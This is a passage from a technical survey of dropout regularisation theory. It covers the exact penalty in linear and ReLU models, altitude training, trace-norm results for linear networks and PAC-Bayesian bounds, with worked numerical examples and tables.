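A second-order approximation is accurate only when the masks change the score a little, and masks that remove a feature with a large weight change it a lot. Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, therefore studied the exact penalty. Its difference from the approximation already appears with one feature of value 1 and p = 1/2, where the score under a mask is either 0 or 2w:

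| Weight w | Exact penalty | Second-order approximation | Weight decay, w²/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.329 | 0.141 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.346 | 0.011 | 8 |

As the prediction becomes confident, the approximation falls back towards zero, while the exact penalty keeps rising and levels off at ½ ln 2, about 0.347. For a single non-zero weight, Helmbold and Long prove that the limit is q ln 2 times the fraction of examples in which the feature is present. When the weight is large, the masks that keep the feature have an average loss no higher than the unmasked model's, so the penalty comes from the fraction q of masks that remove it, each of which gives a loss of ln 2.

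So confident predictions don't necessarily make the penalty small, but dropout still favours rare features, because the limit is proportional to how often the feature occurs. The limit also explains why dropout can allow a very large weight. With all weights at zero, the dropout criterion is ln 2, about 0.69, so the penalty at the best weights can't exceed that. The weight decay penalty eventually exceeds this bound as a weight grows, while the dropout penalty for a single weight stays below it.

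With two features, the penalty can fall as a weight grows. For the input (1, 1) with p = 1/2, the weights (8, 0) have a penalty of 0.35 and the weights (8, 8) a penalty of 0.17, because with (8, 8) the prediction fails only if the mask removes both features. Helmbold and Long prove that, for any input with two positive features and p = 1/2, raising one weight from zero lowers the penalty at first if the other weight is positive. If the two features push the prediction in opposite directions on some example, the penalty grows without limit as both weights grow together.

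These two facts make the penalty non-convex. On the input (1, 1) with label 1, compare two settings of the weights with their midpoint:

| Weights | Ordinary loss | Dropout penalty | Dropout criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| (0, −8) | 8.00 | 0.35 | 8.35 |
| Average of the two rows above | 4.00 | 0.35 | 4.35 |
| (4, −4), the midpoint | 0.69 | 1.65 | 2.35 |

At the midpoint, the penalty is above the average of its values at the two ends, so it is not convex, while the criterion is below its own average. The dropout criterion is always convex in the weights of these models because it is an average of convex losses, one for each mask. The penalty is the criterion minus the ordinary loss, and a difference of two convex functions need not be convex. This does not make training harder here, because gradient descent minimises the sum of the loss and the penalty, which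 is the convex criterion. But it does make dropout different from weight decay, whose penalty is convex. Helmbold and Long prove that no convex function can approximate the dropout penalty to within any constant factor.

Whether this preference helps depends on the data. One of their examples has three equally likely inputs, (10, −1), (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1), all with label 1. Equal positive weights classify all three correctly, and mild weight decay finds a perfect classifier. Dropout with q of at least 1/3 misclassifies at least one. When a mask removes the first feature, the first two inputs push the second weight below zero, but classifying all three correctly requires it to be positive.

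The same thing happens with many features. Suppose one feature is right 90% of the time, and a narrow majority of the others is right on every example, though not always the same ones. A majority vote of the others is perfect, and weight decay finds a perfect classifier. But a vote needs many weights whose contributions often oppose one another, which the dropout penalty discourages. With q = 1/2 and more than 125 features, dropout errs at least 10% of the time. Dropout does better when one feature is very accurate but small, and the others are larger but much less reliable. Using the accurate feature then takes a very large weight, which weight decay penalises. In Helmbold and Long's construction, weight decay errs at least 30% of the time, while dropout errs only as often as the accurate feature does. These comparisons use the full distribution of the data, so they show which classifier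 each method selects but don't measure overfitting to a finite sample.

### Altitude training

In *Altitude Training*, Wager, Fithian and colleagues (2014) do deal with finite samples, for linear classifiers that sort documents by word counts. They assume a Poisson topic model. Each document's label determines how likely each topic is, and the topic sets the average count of every word. Given the topic, the counts are independent draws from Poisson distributions, whose variance equals their mean. The paper's version of dropout deletes each occurrence of a word with probability q, so with q = 1/2 the classifier trains on documents missing about half their words and is tested on whole ones.

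The gain comes from training on shorter documents than those used at test time. Fix a classifier and a topic, and let z be the mean score divided by its standard deviation. In a long document the score is close to Gaussian, so the chance that it lands on the wrong side of zero is roughly exp(−z²/2). Deleting half of the words halves both the mean and the variance, which halves z². The error on whole documents is therefore roughly the square of the error on the half-documents used in training. With z = 2.5, the exact Gaussian error rates are 3.9% on half-documents and 0.6% on whole ones. The square of 3.9% is 0.15%, so the rule is crude at this size. Wager and colleagues compare dropout to athletes training at altitude and competing at sea level.

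For a general drop probability, the power is 1/p. Let d be the number of words in the vocabulary and L the average length of documents on the topic with the shortest ones. Standard theory bounds the excess error, the amount by which a learned linear classifier does worse than the best one, by a multiple of √(d/N), ignoring logarithms. With dropout, the bound becomes a multiple of

(√(d/N))^(1/p) + 1/√L,

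which for p = 1/2 is d/N + 1/√L. If d/N is 0.01, the first term falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but documents of 100 words add 0.1 and cancel the gain. Only with documents of about 10,000 words does the extra term fall to 0.01. These figures leave out the constants, which worsen as q approaches 1.

The theorem covers classifiers that minimise the number of training errors rather than the logistic loss. It also assumes that many words carry the signal, that no topic is too rare or ambiguous, and that some linear rule classifies thinned documents almost as well as a rule that is given the topic.

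The faster rate can come with bias, because the bound measures excess error relative to the best linear classifier for shortened documents, which may not be the best one for whole documents. If every topic has the same average length, deleting words does not change the probability of a label given a particular set of word counts, so the ideal decision boundary does not move. But when that boundary is curved, the best straight approximation for short documents differs from the best one for long documents, and a linear classifier trained without dropout does better given enough data. On 2,000 film reviews, 1,200 of them used for training, more dropout led to faster early improvement and an earlier plateau.

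Wager and colleagues write that without the Poisson assumption, dropout improves generalisation only by a multiplicative factor. They point to weight decay in linear regression, where the gain is a constant factor, and to McAllester's bound, which shrinks in proportion to the keep probability. The better exponent depends on their assumption about documents as well as on dropout.

Other results for single-layer models assume less about the data but guarantee something different. Jain, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015), in *To Drop or Not to Drop*, prove an excess loss of order 1/N for linear models with a sufficiently curved loss, where the usual rate without such curvature in the weights is 1/√N. But they measure the loss with dropout masks applied. For the ordinary loss in linear regression, their result gives only 1/√N, and for other losses they leave open how much the two losses differ. *Machine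 Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) guarantees performance on data that differ from the training examples by random multiplicative noise, but new examples need not differ from them in this way.

Experimental results for small training sets also conflict. Wager and colleagues found that heavy dropout helped logistic regression most when there was little training data. Jain and colleagues found that dropout's lead over weight decay narrowed as they removed training documents.

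### Gradient descent with fresh masks

The results so far describe the minimiser of the dropout criterion, which the weights may not reach in training. For linear regression with a fixed learning rate, Clara and colleagues find that the expected weights approach the minimiser exponentially fast, but in general the weights themselves keep fluctuating around it however long training lasts.

Two identical features show why. Suppose both always equal 1 and the target is 1, and use masks without the 1/p rescaling, as Clara and colleagues do. A mask that keeps one feature pushes its weight towards 1, while a mask that keeps both pushes the sum of the weights towards 1. No pair of weights satisfies every mask, so each step undoes part of another. If the features are uncorrelated, the conflict disappears, because each weight has the same target whichever other features survive. Clara and colleagues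 prove that the leftover variance is then zero. They also prove that it is at least a positive amount proportional to the learning rate when every feature correlates with at least one other and the data determine all the weights.

In this model the extra noise does not improve the estimate. The minimiser of the dropout criterion has the smallest variance among all estimators that have the same average and are linear in the targets, up to an added constant. In the long run, the fluctuating weights have the same average as the minimiser but a larger variance. Averaging the weights over all steps so far removes this extra variance, although the running average approaches the minimiser more slowly than the expected weights do.

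Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, extend the analysis to stochastic gradient descent. For a suitable constant learning rate, the weights settle into a single stable distribution that does not depend on where training began. They show that this also holds with full gradients, even when the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined. Ordinary gradient descent leaves those combinations at their starting values, but dropout changes them because its penalty applies to every weight.

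Clara and colleagues also analyse random gradient masking, which computes the gradient with the full model and then updates only a random subset of the weights. If the data determine all the weights, it converges to the ordinary least-squares solution, without a penalty or lasting fluctuation. Random updates alone therefore do not regularise a linear model. The masks have to change the prediction before the gradient is computed. This fits the earlier finding that dropout boosting, which uses the same masks but a different training signal, lost dropout's advantage.

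## Networks with hidden layers, where the penalty is non-convex

Gradient descent on a non-convex function can stop at weights that are not the best. Papers often call dropout's penalty or its training problem "highly" or "very" non-convex, but these words are a poor guide to how hard training is. Helmbold and Long call the dropout penalty "very non-convex" even in single-layer models, where the dropout criterion is convex and training is easy. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, call the training problem of a linear network with dropout "highly non-convex", but prove that in some cases it has no bad local minima. More useful questions are which weights the penalty favours and whether training can reach them.

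### What dropout adds to a non-convex loss

Take a network with one input x, whose mean square is 1, two linear hidden units and one output. The weights are tied, so the first hidden unit has incoming and outgoing weight u₁, and the second has u₂. The output is (u₁² + u₂²)x. If the target is 2x, the ordinary loss is (2 − u₁² − u₂²)², which is 0 on the circle u₁² + u₂² = 2 and 4 at the origin.

Masks on the hidden units add the penalty (q/p)(u₁⁴ + u₂⁴). With p = 1/2, four separate minima replace the circle. At each, both weights have size 0.82 and the criterion is 1.33. A saddle point lies between each pair of neighbouring minima. At the saddle point (0, 1), for example, the gradient is zero, but moving u₁ in either direction lowers the criterion. The four minima differ only in the signs of the weights and give the same output, 1.33x, so none is worse than the others.

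This network is linear, and its masks act only on the last hidden layer. With ReLU units and masks in earlier layers, the penalty behaves differently.

### A penalty that can be negative

Helmbold and Long show the difference with a network whose squared error is 64 without dropout but 54 on average over its dropout masks. It has two inputs, two ReLU hidden units and one linear output, with every weight equal to 1 and every bias equal to 0. Its one training example has input (1, −1) and target 8. Dropout keeps each input and hidden unit with probability p = 1/2, so there are sixteen equally likely masks.

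Without a mask, each hidden unit receives 1 − 1 = 0, and the output is 0. If a mask keeps only the first input, that input doubles to 2, and both hidden units compute 2. Each hidden unit that the mask keeps then doubles its output to 4. All other masks on the inputs give the hidden units a sum of 0 or −2, so the units output 0.

| Inputs kept | Hidden units kept | Number of masks | Output | Squared error |
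|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | Both | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the first | One | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| All other cases | | 13 | 0 | 64 |

The dropout criterion is (0 + 2 × 16 + 13 × 64)/16 = 54 and the ordinary loss is 64, so the penalty is −10.

The general formula explains the sign. Write f for the full network's output and f̃ for the output under a mask. For squared loss,

penalty = average of (f̃ − f)² + 2(f − y) × average of (f̃ − f).

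The second term is zero when masks act only on the last hidden layer. In this example the masks shift the average output from 0 to 1. The first term is 6 and the second is −2y, so the penalty is 6 − 2y. With the same input and weights, it is 6 if the target is 0 and −10 if the target is 8. In generalised linear models, the penalty is never negative and does not depend on the labels.

The penalty also need not rise with the drop probability. For a general p, the formula for this network becomes

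penalty = 2q × ((1 + p)/p² − 2y).

With y = 8, the penalty is −2.7 at a drop probability of q = 0.1, −10 at q = 0.5 and 22.4 at q = 0.8. Raising the drop probability therefore does not always regularise a given set of weights more strongly.

Helmbold and Long prove that the penalty of a ReLU network can be negative only if some weight, bias or input is negative. If none is negative, every ReLU unit passes on its input sum unchanged under every mask, so the network behaves like a linear one, whose penalty is the mask variance. Trained networks normally have weights of both signs, so the result rules out a negative penalty for few of them.

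The weight-decay penalty is never negative, so the ordinary training loss is never higher than the penalised loss that training minimises. With dropout in several layers, the penalty can be negative, and the loss minimised under dropout can then be lower than the ordinary loss. A low dropout loss therefore does not ensure that the full network fits the training data.

### Rescaling the layers

Dropout does not penalise large weights as such. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into one hidden layer, and that layer's biases, by a positive number c multiplies each unit's output by c, because max(0, cz) = c × max(0, z). The dropout mask still multiplies that output by 0 or 1/p, so dividing the weights into the next layer by c cancels the factor. The network's output is then the same as before for every input and every mask, so the ordinary loss, the dropout penalty and the criterion are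 unchanged.

Helmbold and Long conclude that the dropout criterion has no isolated minima. Varying c continuously traces a curve of equally good weights through any minimum. The tied network above has isolated minima only because tying the weights rules out this rescaling.

Even without isolated minima, there can be bad local minima, because a curve of them can lie well above the global minimum. The invariance does explain much of the non-convexity. If a single hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v does best when uv = 1, then (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are both optimal, but their midpoint, (5.05, 5.05), is not, because its product is 25.5. The ordinary loss has the same invariance.

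Unlike the dropout penalty, weight decay depends on how the product uv is split between u and v, since the sum of squared weights is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). As a result, weight decay can remove a weak signal entirely, while dropout only shrinks it. For an input of 1 and a target of 1, adding γ(u² + v²) to the loss gives a best product of 1 − γ, which reaches zero at γ = 1. Dropout on the hidden unit gives a best product of p, the probability of keeping the unit, which is never zero. Helmbold and Long prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer on a data set of two examples. They show that beyond a certain strength of weight decay, the best network has all weights equal to zero.

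Helmbold and Long also prove that rescaling the input features does not change how the dropout criterion ranks deep networks, as is also true in linear regression. In a simulation with ten training examples, they multiplied the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The factor affected the training loss under weight decay but not under dropout. The criterion is invariant but the path of training is not, because the gradient for u is proportional to v, so a step from (10, 0.1) differs from a step from (1, 1). They suggest that switching to equivalent weights with better gradients may help training, but they did not test this.

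### Growth with depth

Helmbold and Long also compare how the two penalties grow as a network gets deeper. Their example has K inputs, all equal to 1, and d layers of weights, with m units in each hidden layer. All weights equal the same positive number c, chosen so that the output is exactly the target y:

c = (y/(K mᵈ⁻¹))^(1/d).

All quantities are positive, so the ReLU units act as linear units. Under a mask, the output is proportional to the number of units kept in the first layer times the number kept in the second, and so on. For p = 1/2, the mean square of the number kept among m units is 1 + 1/m times its squared mean. The layers are independent, so these factors multiply, which gives

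dropout penalty = y² × ((1 + 1/K)(1 + 1/m)ᵈ⁻¹ − 1).

This is at least y²/K. The sum of squared weights is c² times the number of weights, Km + (d − 2)m² + m. If the target grows exponentially with depth, the dropout penalty does too, while the sum of squared weights grows at most about in proportion to depth. With 4 inputs, 100 units in each hidden layer and a target of 2ᵈ, the formulas give:

| Layers of weights, d | Target, y | Dropout penalty | Dropout penalty divided by y² | Sum of squared weights |
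|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.2 | 0.26 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 308 | 0.30 | 44 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 385,000 | 0.37 | 61 |

Most of the growth in the penalty comes from the target. Relative to y², the penalty rises only from 0.26 to 0.37, because each extra layer of 100 units multiplies the mean square of the output by just 1.01. The theorem therefore shows that small weights in a deep network can produce a large output, which dropout penalises and weight decay barely penalises. It does not show that dropout regularises deeper networks exponentially more when the target stays the same. It also concerns one particular setting of the weights on one example, not the weights that training would find. Helmbold and Long suggest that, because dropout penalises these large outputs, it may reflect the complexity of a deep network better than weight decay does.

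### Two-layer linear networks and the trace norm

Non-convex problems can still have exact solutions. The best-understood case is a network with one hidden layer of m linear units and several outputs. The network multiplies its input by a matrix M, which is the product of the two weight matrices, and the ordinary loss depends only on M. Many choices of weights give the same M, but their dropout penalties can differ.

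Suppose that the input features are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. Let sⱼ be the length of unit j's incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. The dropout penalty is then

(q/p)(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²).

Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, derive the same penalty for matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of data by a product of two smaller matrices. Their masks delete matching columns of the two smaller matrices.

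To find which M dropout favours, we minimise the penalty over all weights that give the same M. The result depends on the singular values of M, the factors by which M stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of M, and the sum of the singular values is its **trace norm**, also called the nuclear norm. Penalising the trace norm is a standard way to get low-rank matrices.

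Two inequalities give a lower limit on the penalty. First, for a fixed total s₁ + … + sₘ, the sum of squares is smallest when all the sⱼ are equal, so it is at least (s₁ + … + sₘ)²/m. Second, the contribution of unit j to M is a matrix with a single non-zero singular value, sⱼ. The trace norm of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their trace norms, so s₁ + … + sₘ is at least the trace norm of M. Together these give

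dropout penalty ≥ (q/(pm)) × (trace norm of M)².

Mianjy and colleagues prove that some choice of weights reaches this limit whenever the rank of M is at most m. Their construction starts with weights that assign one singular value to each hidden unit, which makes the second inequality an equality. It then rotates the hidden layer, replacing its units with mixtures of one another, and undoes the rotation in the outgoing weights, so M is unchanged. A suitable rotation makes all the sⱼ equal.

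Suppose M has singular values 4 and 1 and there are two hidden units. If each unit handles one singular value, the penalty is (q/p)(16 + 1) = 17q/p. Rotating by 45 degrees gives both units s = 2.5, and the penalty falls to 12.5q/p, which is (q/(2p)) × 5².

The search over weights therefore reduces to a search over M, in which one minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the squared trace norm. Both terms are convex in M. If the hidden layer is too narrow to produce every M, a limit on the rank remains, but Mianjy and colleagues still find the exact solution. The best M has the same directions as the matrix that fits the data best, but dropout subtracts the same amount from each singular value and sets to zero any that would become negative. The amount subtracted is q/(pm) times the sum of the singular values that remain. For a best-fitting matrix with singular values 4 and 1, this gives:

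| Hidden units, m | Keep probability, p | Amount subtracted | Singular values with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 3.50 and 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 and 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 3.77 and 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 3.98 and 0.98 |

Stronger dropout can remove the weaker direction altogether, which never happens in single-output networks. Removing that direction helps on new data if it is mostly noise, but hurts if it is signal.

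The table also shows that the effect fades as the layer gets wider. Cavazza and colleagues show why: duplicating every hidden unit and dividing all weights by √2 leaves the product M unchanged but halves the penalty, so repeated duplication drives the penalty towards zero. If the number of units is free, dropout with a fixed keep probability therefore does not constrain M. They propose lowering the keep probability as m grows, to p₁/(m − (m − 1)p₁), where p₁ is the value for a single unit. With p₁ = 0.9, this is 0.47 for 10 units and 0.05 for 160. In a test on a matrix of rank 10 with added noise, a fixed keep probability of 0.9 hardly changed the small singular values that came from the noise, while the adjusted one recovered the true rank.

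Experiments on film ratings fit this dependence on width. Arora and colleagues factorised MovieLens, a table of 10 million ratings by 72,000 users, and dropped columns of the factors during training. Since each user rates few films, the task is to predict the missing entries. The expected penalty, minimised over the factors, is again a squared trace norm divided by m, except that each row and column counts according to how often its entries appear. They tried drop probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4. The table gives the root mean squared error on held-out ratings:

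| Columns, m | Without dropout, end of training | Without dropout, best step | Best with dropout | Drop probability, q | q/(pm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.1 | 0.0037 |
| 70 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.776 | 0.3 | 0.0061 |
| 110 | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.774 | 0.3 | 0.0039 |
| 150 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.4 | 0.0044 |
| 190 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 0.772 | 0.4 | 0.0035 |

The best drop probability rises with the width, and q/(pm), the strength of the trace-norm penalty, stays within a factor of two. The grid of drop probabilities is coarse and stops at 0.4, so the agreement is only rough. Without dropout, the error at the end of training grows with the width, a clear sign of overfitting. Dropout also beat ordinary training stopped at its best step, even though the researchers used the test ratings to pick that step.

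### Deeper linear networks

Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extend the analysis to linear networks with any number of hidden layers. The penalty is still the mask variance, but it now has one term for each group of hidden layers whose masks can act together. With two hidden layers, there is a term for the first, one for the second and one for both. Each term has a lower limit proportional to the squared trace norm of M. Adding them up for k hidden layers of m units gives

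dropout penalty ≥ ν × (trace norm of M)², with ν = (1 + q/(pm))ᵏ − 1.

For p = 1/2, this is the formula from the depth theorem without masks on the inputs. With m = 100, ν is 0.01 for one hidden layer, 0.10 for ten and 1.70 for a hundred.

For networks with more than one hidden layer, it is not known whether some choice of weights always reaches the limit. Mianjy and Arora prove a weaker statement, that ν times the squared trace norm is the convex envelope of the smallest penalty for each M, meaning the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. The limit can be reached when M has rank 1. This lets them find the global minimum when dropout is strong enough to remove every singular value except the largest, σ₁, which requires νσ₁/(1 + ν) to be at least as large as the second singular value. For singular values of 4 and 1, ν must be at least 1/3, whereas a single layer of 100 units with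 p = 1/2 has ν = 0.01. When they trained deep linear networks with several outputs, dropout shrank the singular values and removed some of them, but it did not subtract the same amount from each of the others, as an exact trace-norm penalty would.

With a single output, M always has rank 1 and the condition always holds. The best network is then the least-squares solution divided by 1 + ν. With one hidden layer of 100 units and p = 1/2, the only effect of dropout is to shrink every prediction by about 1%. Arora and colleagues argue that such uniform scaling is not useful regularisation. The trace norm favours simpler matrices only when there are several outputs or, as in matrix completion, when the data are observations of individual entries of M.

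The trace-norm result does not carry over directly to ReLU networks. Arora and colleagues show that if the inputs are symmetric around zero, uncorrelated and of mean square 1, the expected penalty for masks on a single ReLU hidden layer is half of the linear formula, (q/p)(s₁² + … + sₘ²)/2. But the next step of the linear proof rotates the hidden layer, which mixes the units. Because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, this changes the function that the network computes.

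### Which minima training reaches

An exact description of the global minimum is useful only if training reaches that minimum. Mianjy and colleagues address this for linear networks with tied weights, like the one with four minima. They prove that at every local minimum, all hidden units have weight vectors of equal length, however small the drop probability. If the lengths differed, a small rotation could make them more equal and lower the penalty without changing the loss.

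They also prove that, if q/p is small enough, every local minimum is global and every other point with zero gradient has a direction of downward curvature. Gradient descent with some noise can escape from such points. For singular values of 4 and 1 and two hidden units, the condition is q/p < 2/3, or q < 0.4. In general, the condition holds exactly when dropout does not reduce any of the m largest singular values to zero. If the layer has more units than the rank of the best-fitting matrix, the m-th singular value is already zero, so the theorem covers no positive drop probability. This excludes wide layers, where overfitting is the greater concern. The condition is not necessary, since the network with four minima violates it and still has no bad local minimum.

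For networks with separate incoming and outgoing weights, the evidence on local minima comes from simulation. Mianjy and colleagues trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, using q/p of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. On average over 50 runs, training with dropout reached the global minimum value predicted by the theory, and the products sⱼ became equal.

Senen-Cerda and Sanders (2020), in *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks*, study the speed of the final approach. They replace the random steps by gradient flow, a continuous version of gradient descent on the dropout criterion. If it starts close enough to the set of global minima, its distance from that set shrinks exponentially. For a single output, the rate near a minimum with balanced weights is roughly

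2pqσ/(pm + q),

where σ is the singular value of the data matrix. With p = 1/2, the rate is 0.09σ for 10 hidden units and 0.001σ for 1,000. Width slows the approach because some directions redistribute weight among units without changing the output, and only the penalty, which weakens with width, pulls the weights back along them. The rate is highest at p = 1/(1 + √m), which is 0.09 for 100 units. That is much lower than the usual keep probabilities, but a fast approach to the minimum does not make the minimum a good one. The result gives no information about training that starts far from a global minimum.

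An earlier argument was that the noise itself helps training escape poor local minima. Jain and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer and fixed positive outgoing weights. They prove that if the error is large and the output is at least as large overall as the target, a random mask with q = 1/2 lowers the error with probability at least 1/8. With 100 hidden units and outgoing weights of 1, the reduction is at least 2.5%. On average over all masks, however, the error rises by the mask variance, because the masks act only on the last hidden layer. The theorem compares a thinned network with the full one at the same weights and does not follow the weights through later steps. Jain and colleagues state that it does not guarantee reaching the global minimum.

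In deep, narrow networks, masks can also block training. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) analyses masks that leave no path from the input to the output. The chance that a mask removes at least one whole layer is 47% with 20 hidden layers of 5 units and q = 1/2, but negligible with 100 units per layer. According to the paper, there is little literature on whether dropout training converges.

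### From a penalty to a guarantee

For weight decay in a single-layer model, the usual proof of a generalisation guarantee has three steps. First, the problem is convex, so training comes close to the global minimum. Second, the loss plus the penalty at that minimum is no higher than at zero weights, where the penalty is zero. Since the loss is never negative, the penalty at the minimum is at most the loss at zero weights. Third, the weights within this limit give a restricted class of functions, and the Rademacher complexity of that class bounds the generalisation gap.

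Non-convexity breaks the first step, because training may end at weights that are worse than the global minimum. This is the easiest failure to fix. One can evaluate the penalty at the weights training reached and bound the complexity of all networks whose penalty is no larger. This bound holds whether or not those weights are a global minimum. In two-layer linear networks, the problem is convex when written in terms of M instead of the weights, apart from any limit on the rank, so finding the global minimum doesn't require this fix.

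The other steps cause more trouble, for reasons that have little to do with convexity. When masks act below a ReLU, the penalty can be negative, so a low criterion does not guarantee a low ordinary loss. A small penalty also does not imply small weights. Arora and colleagues show that, for suitably chosen inputs of length 1, a single ReLU unit can have a bounded penalty and an arbitrarily long weight vector. They obtain guarantees from the penalty for networks with one hidden layer, but only by adding a condition on the inputs. For deep ReLU networks with masks in several layers, the penalty also depends on the labels, and the results for linear networks do not describe which functions have a small penalty.

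## PAC-Bayesian bounds and variance across training sets

A PAC-Bayesian bound holds whether or not the training problem is convex, and it does not require a description of the networks that have a small dropout penalty. It applies to a predictor that draws its weights at random from a learned distribution, much as a network does when its dropout masks stay on after training. The bound grows with the distance between that distribution and one fixed before training. McAllester's tutorial contains two such bounds that are relevant to dropout. One includes a penalty on the size of the weights that is smaller with dropout masks, and the other includes a penalty on variance across training sets.

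### The PAC-Bayesian theorem

Choose a distribution P over weights, the prior, before seeing the training data. Let Q, the posterior, be any distribution over weights, however training arrived at it. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, write L(Q) for the expected loss on new data of a predictor that draws its weights from Q, and L̂(Q) for its average loss on the N training examples. Fix two numbers in advance, λ > 1/2 and a small δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every Q satisfies

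L(Q) ≤ [L̂(Q) + (λ/N)(KL(Q, P) + ln(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2λ)),

where KL(Q, P) is the KL divergence from Q to P. The proof that McAllester gives has three main steps.

1. Fix one set of weights. Its training loss is an average of N independent losses, so it is very unlikely to lie far below the expected loss. To express this, the proof defines a measure G of how far the training loss falls short, and shows that the average of exp(N × G) over training sets is at most 1.
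2. Average over weights drawn from P. Because P does not depend on the training set, the average of exp(N × G) is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ for at most a fraction δ of training sets.
3. Move from P to Q. For any function of the weights, its average under Q is at most KL(Q, P) plus the logarithm of the average under P of its exponential. Applied to N × G, this gives an average G under Q of at most (KL(Q, P) + ln(1/δ))/N.

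Some algebra turns the limit on G into the bound. Many recent papers use a version without λ, which *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) attributes to McAllester's earlier work:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √((KL(Q, P) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

### A bound for dropout

To apply the theorem to dropout, McAllester uses the same masks in the prior and the posterior. Let θ be the vector of trained weights. A sample from Q is obtained by keeping each weight in θ with probability p, adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each weight kept, and setting the others to 0. A sample from P is obtained in the same way, with θ replaced by the zero vector.

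The divergence is a sum over weights. A dropped weight is 0 under both distributions and adds nothing. If the mask keeps a weight θⱼ and the noise is ε, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

(θⱼ + ε)²/2 − ε²/2 = θⱼε + θⱼ²/2,

which averages to θⱼ²/2. The mask keeps the weight with probability p, so

KL(Q, P) = (p/2)(θ₁² + θ₂² + …).

Without masks the factor is 1/2, so dropout reduces the charge for the weights by the factor p. Take N = 60,000 training examples, a sum of squared weights of 20,000, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The bound is then twice the training loss plus a complexity part:

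| Drop probability, q | Complexity part | Rise in training loss that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.167 |

At q = 0.5 the complexity part falls by 0.167. Since the bound multiplies the training loss by 2, dropout lowers the bound only if it raises the training loss by less than 0.083. The version without λ gives almost the same limit, because its square-root term falls from 0.289 to 0.204.

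The complexity term alone favours dropping everything. It almost vanishes at a drop probability of q = 1, but every weight is then 0, and the classifier is wrong 90% of the time on ten equally common digits. McAllester points out that the training loss has to offset the reduction in complexity. The tutorial says this loss is large when the drop probability is "very small", but the sense requires a value near 1. The bound therefore predicts a best drop probability only if we already know how the training loss responds to dropout. Even then, it gives only upper limits on the loss, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller loss.

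The bound also uses different noise from ordinary dropout. A reviewer whose comments the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published alongside *Altitude Training* objected that McAllester combines on/off masks with Gaussian noise, while dropout normally uses only masks. The proof needs the Gaussian noise because with masks alone the divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite, as in the Bayesian account of dropout. But noise of variance 1 is large. If a million weights have a sum of squares of 20,000, a typical weight is 0.14, about a seventh of the noise's standard deviation. If typical weights were as large as that standard deviation, the complexity part would be 8.3 at p = 1/2, making the bound vacuous.

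In a linear classifier, shrinking the weights gives the same saving in divergence as dropout. Suppose that the classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, that the input has length 1 and many features of similar size, and that the score without noise is s. Under the dropout posterior, the average score is ps, and the Gaussian noise on the surviving weights gives the score a variance of about p. The error rate depends on the ratio of the average to the standard deviation, which is √p × s. Multiplying all weights by √p instead of masking them gives the same ratio and the same divergence, (p/2)(θ₁² + θ₂² + …). With p = 1/2 and s = 3, the Gaussian noise causes errors 1.7% of the time in either version, against 0.13% for the original weights. Under dropout, the score also varies from mask to mask, which causes further errors on examples that the classifier usually gets right.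 For such a classifier, the bound gives no reason to prefer dropout to smaller weights.

Wager, Fithian and colleagues had also tried to prove bounds that treat dropout as regularisation. They told the NeurIPS reviewers that they "didn't get any strong results" and that *Altitude Training* began when they studied shortening documents instead.

### Bounds computed for trained networks

For trained networks, the divergence is often so large that the bound is uninformative. In *MAGDrop*, Safder and Kim (2025) measured the divergence for the last layer of a 13-layer network that classifies the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained the network on half of the 50,000 training images, froze everything except the 6,000 weights of the last layer, and trained those on the other half. The prior can depend on the first half because the bound is computed only on the second half. With a little Gaussian noise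 on the last layer's weights, the network misclassified about 7% of the second half, but the divergence was 8,625 and the bound was 44%.

They then restricted the last layer's movement and its noise to 50 random directions. The divergence fell to 10.8 and the bound to 18.8%, with a training error of about 17%. Because the divergence was so small, the second half of the data hardly changed the classifier, so the bound is close to an ordinary test on held-out images. The accuracy of the network with average weights fell from 83.7% to 82.3%. Their method also adapts the noise to the size of each direction's recent gradients, but this made no clear difference, since randomly shuffling the noise levels gave a bound of 18.4%.

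The guarantee covers a predictor that draws new weights for every image, but the reported accuracy was measured on the network with average weights. McAllester's bound has the same limitation, since dropout is normally off at test time. Safder and Kim state that extending the guarantee to the average-weight network needs a separate argument.

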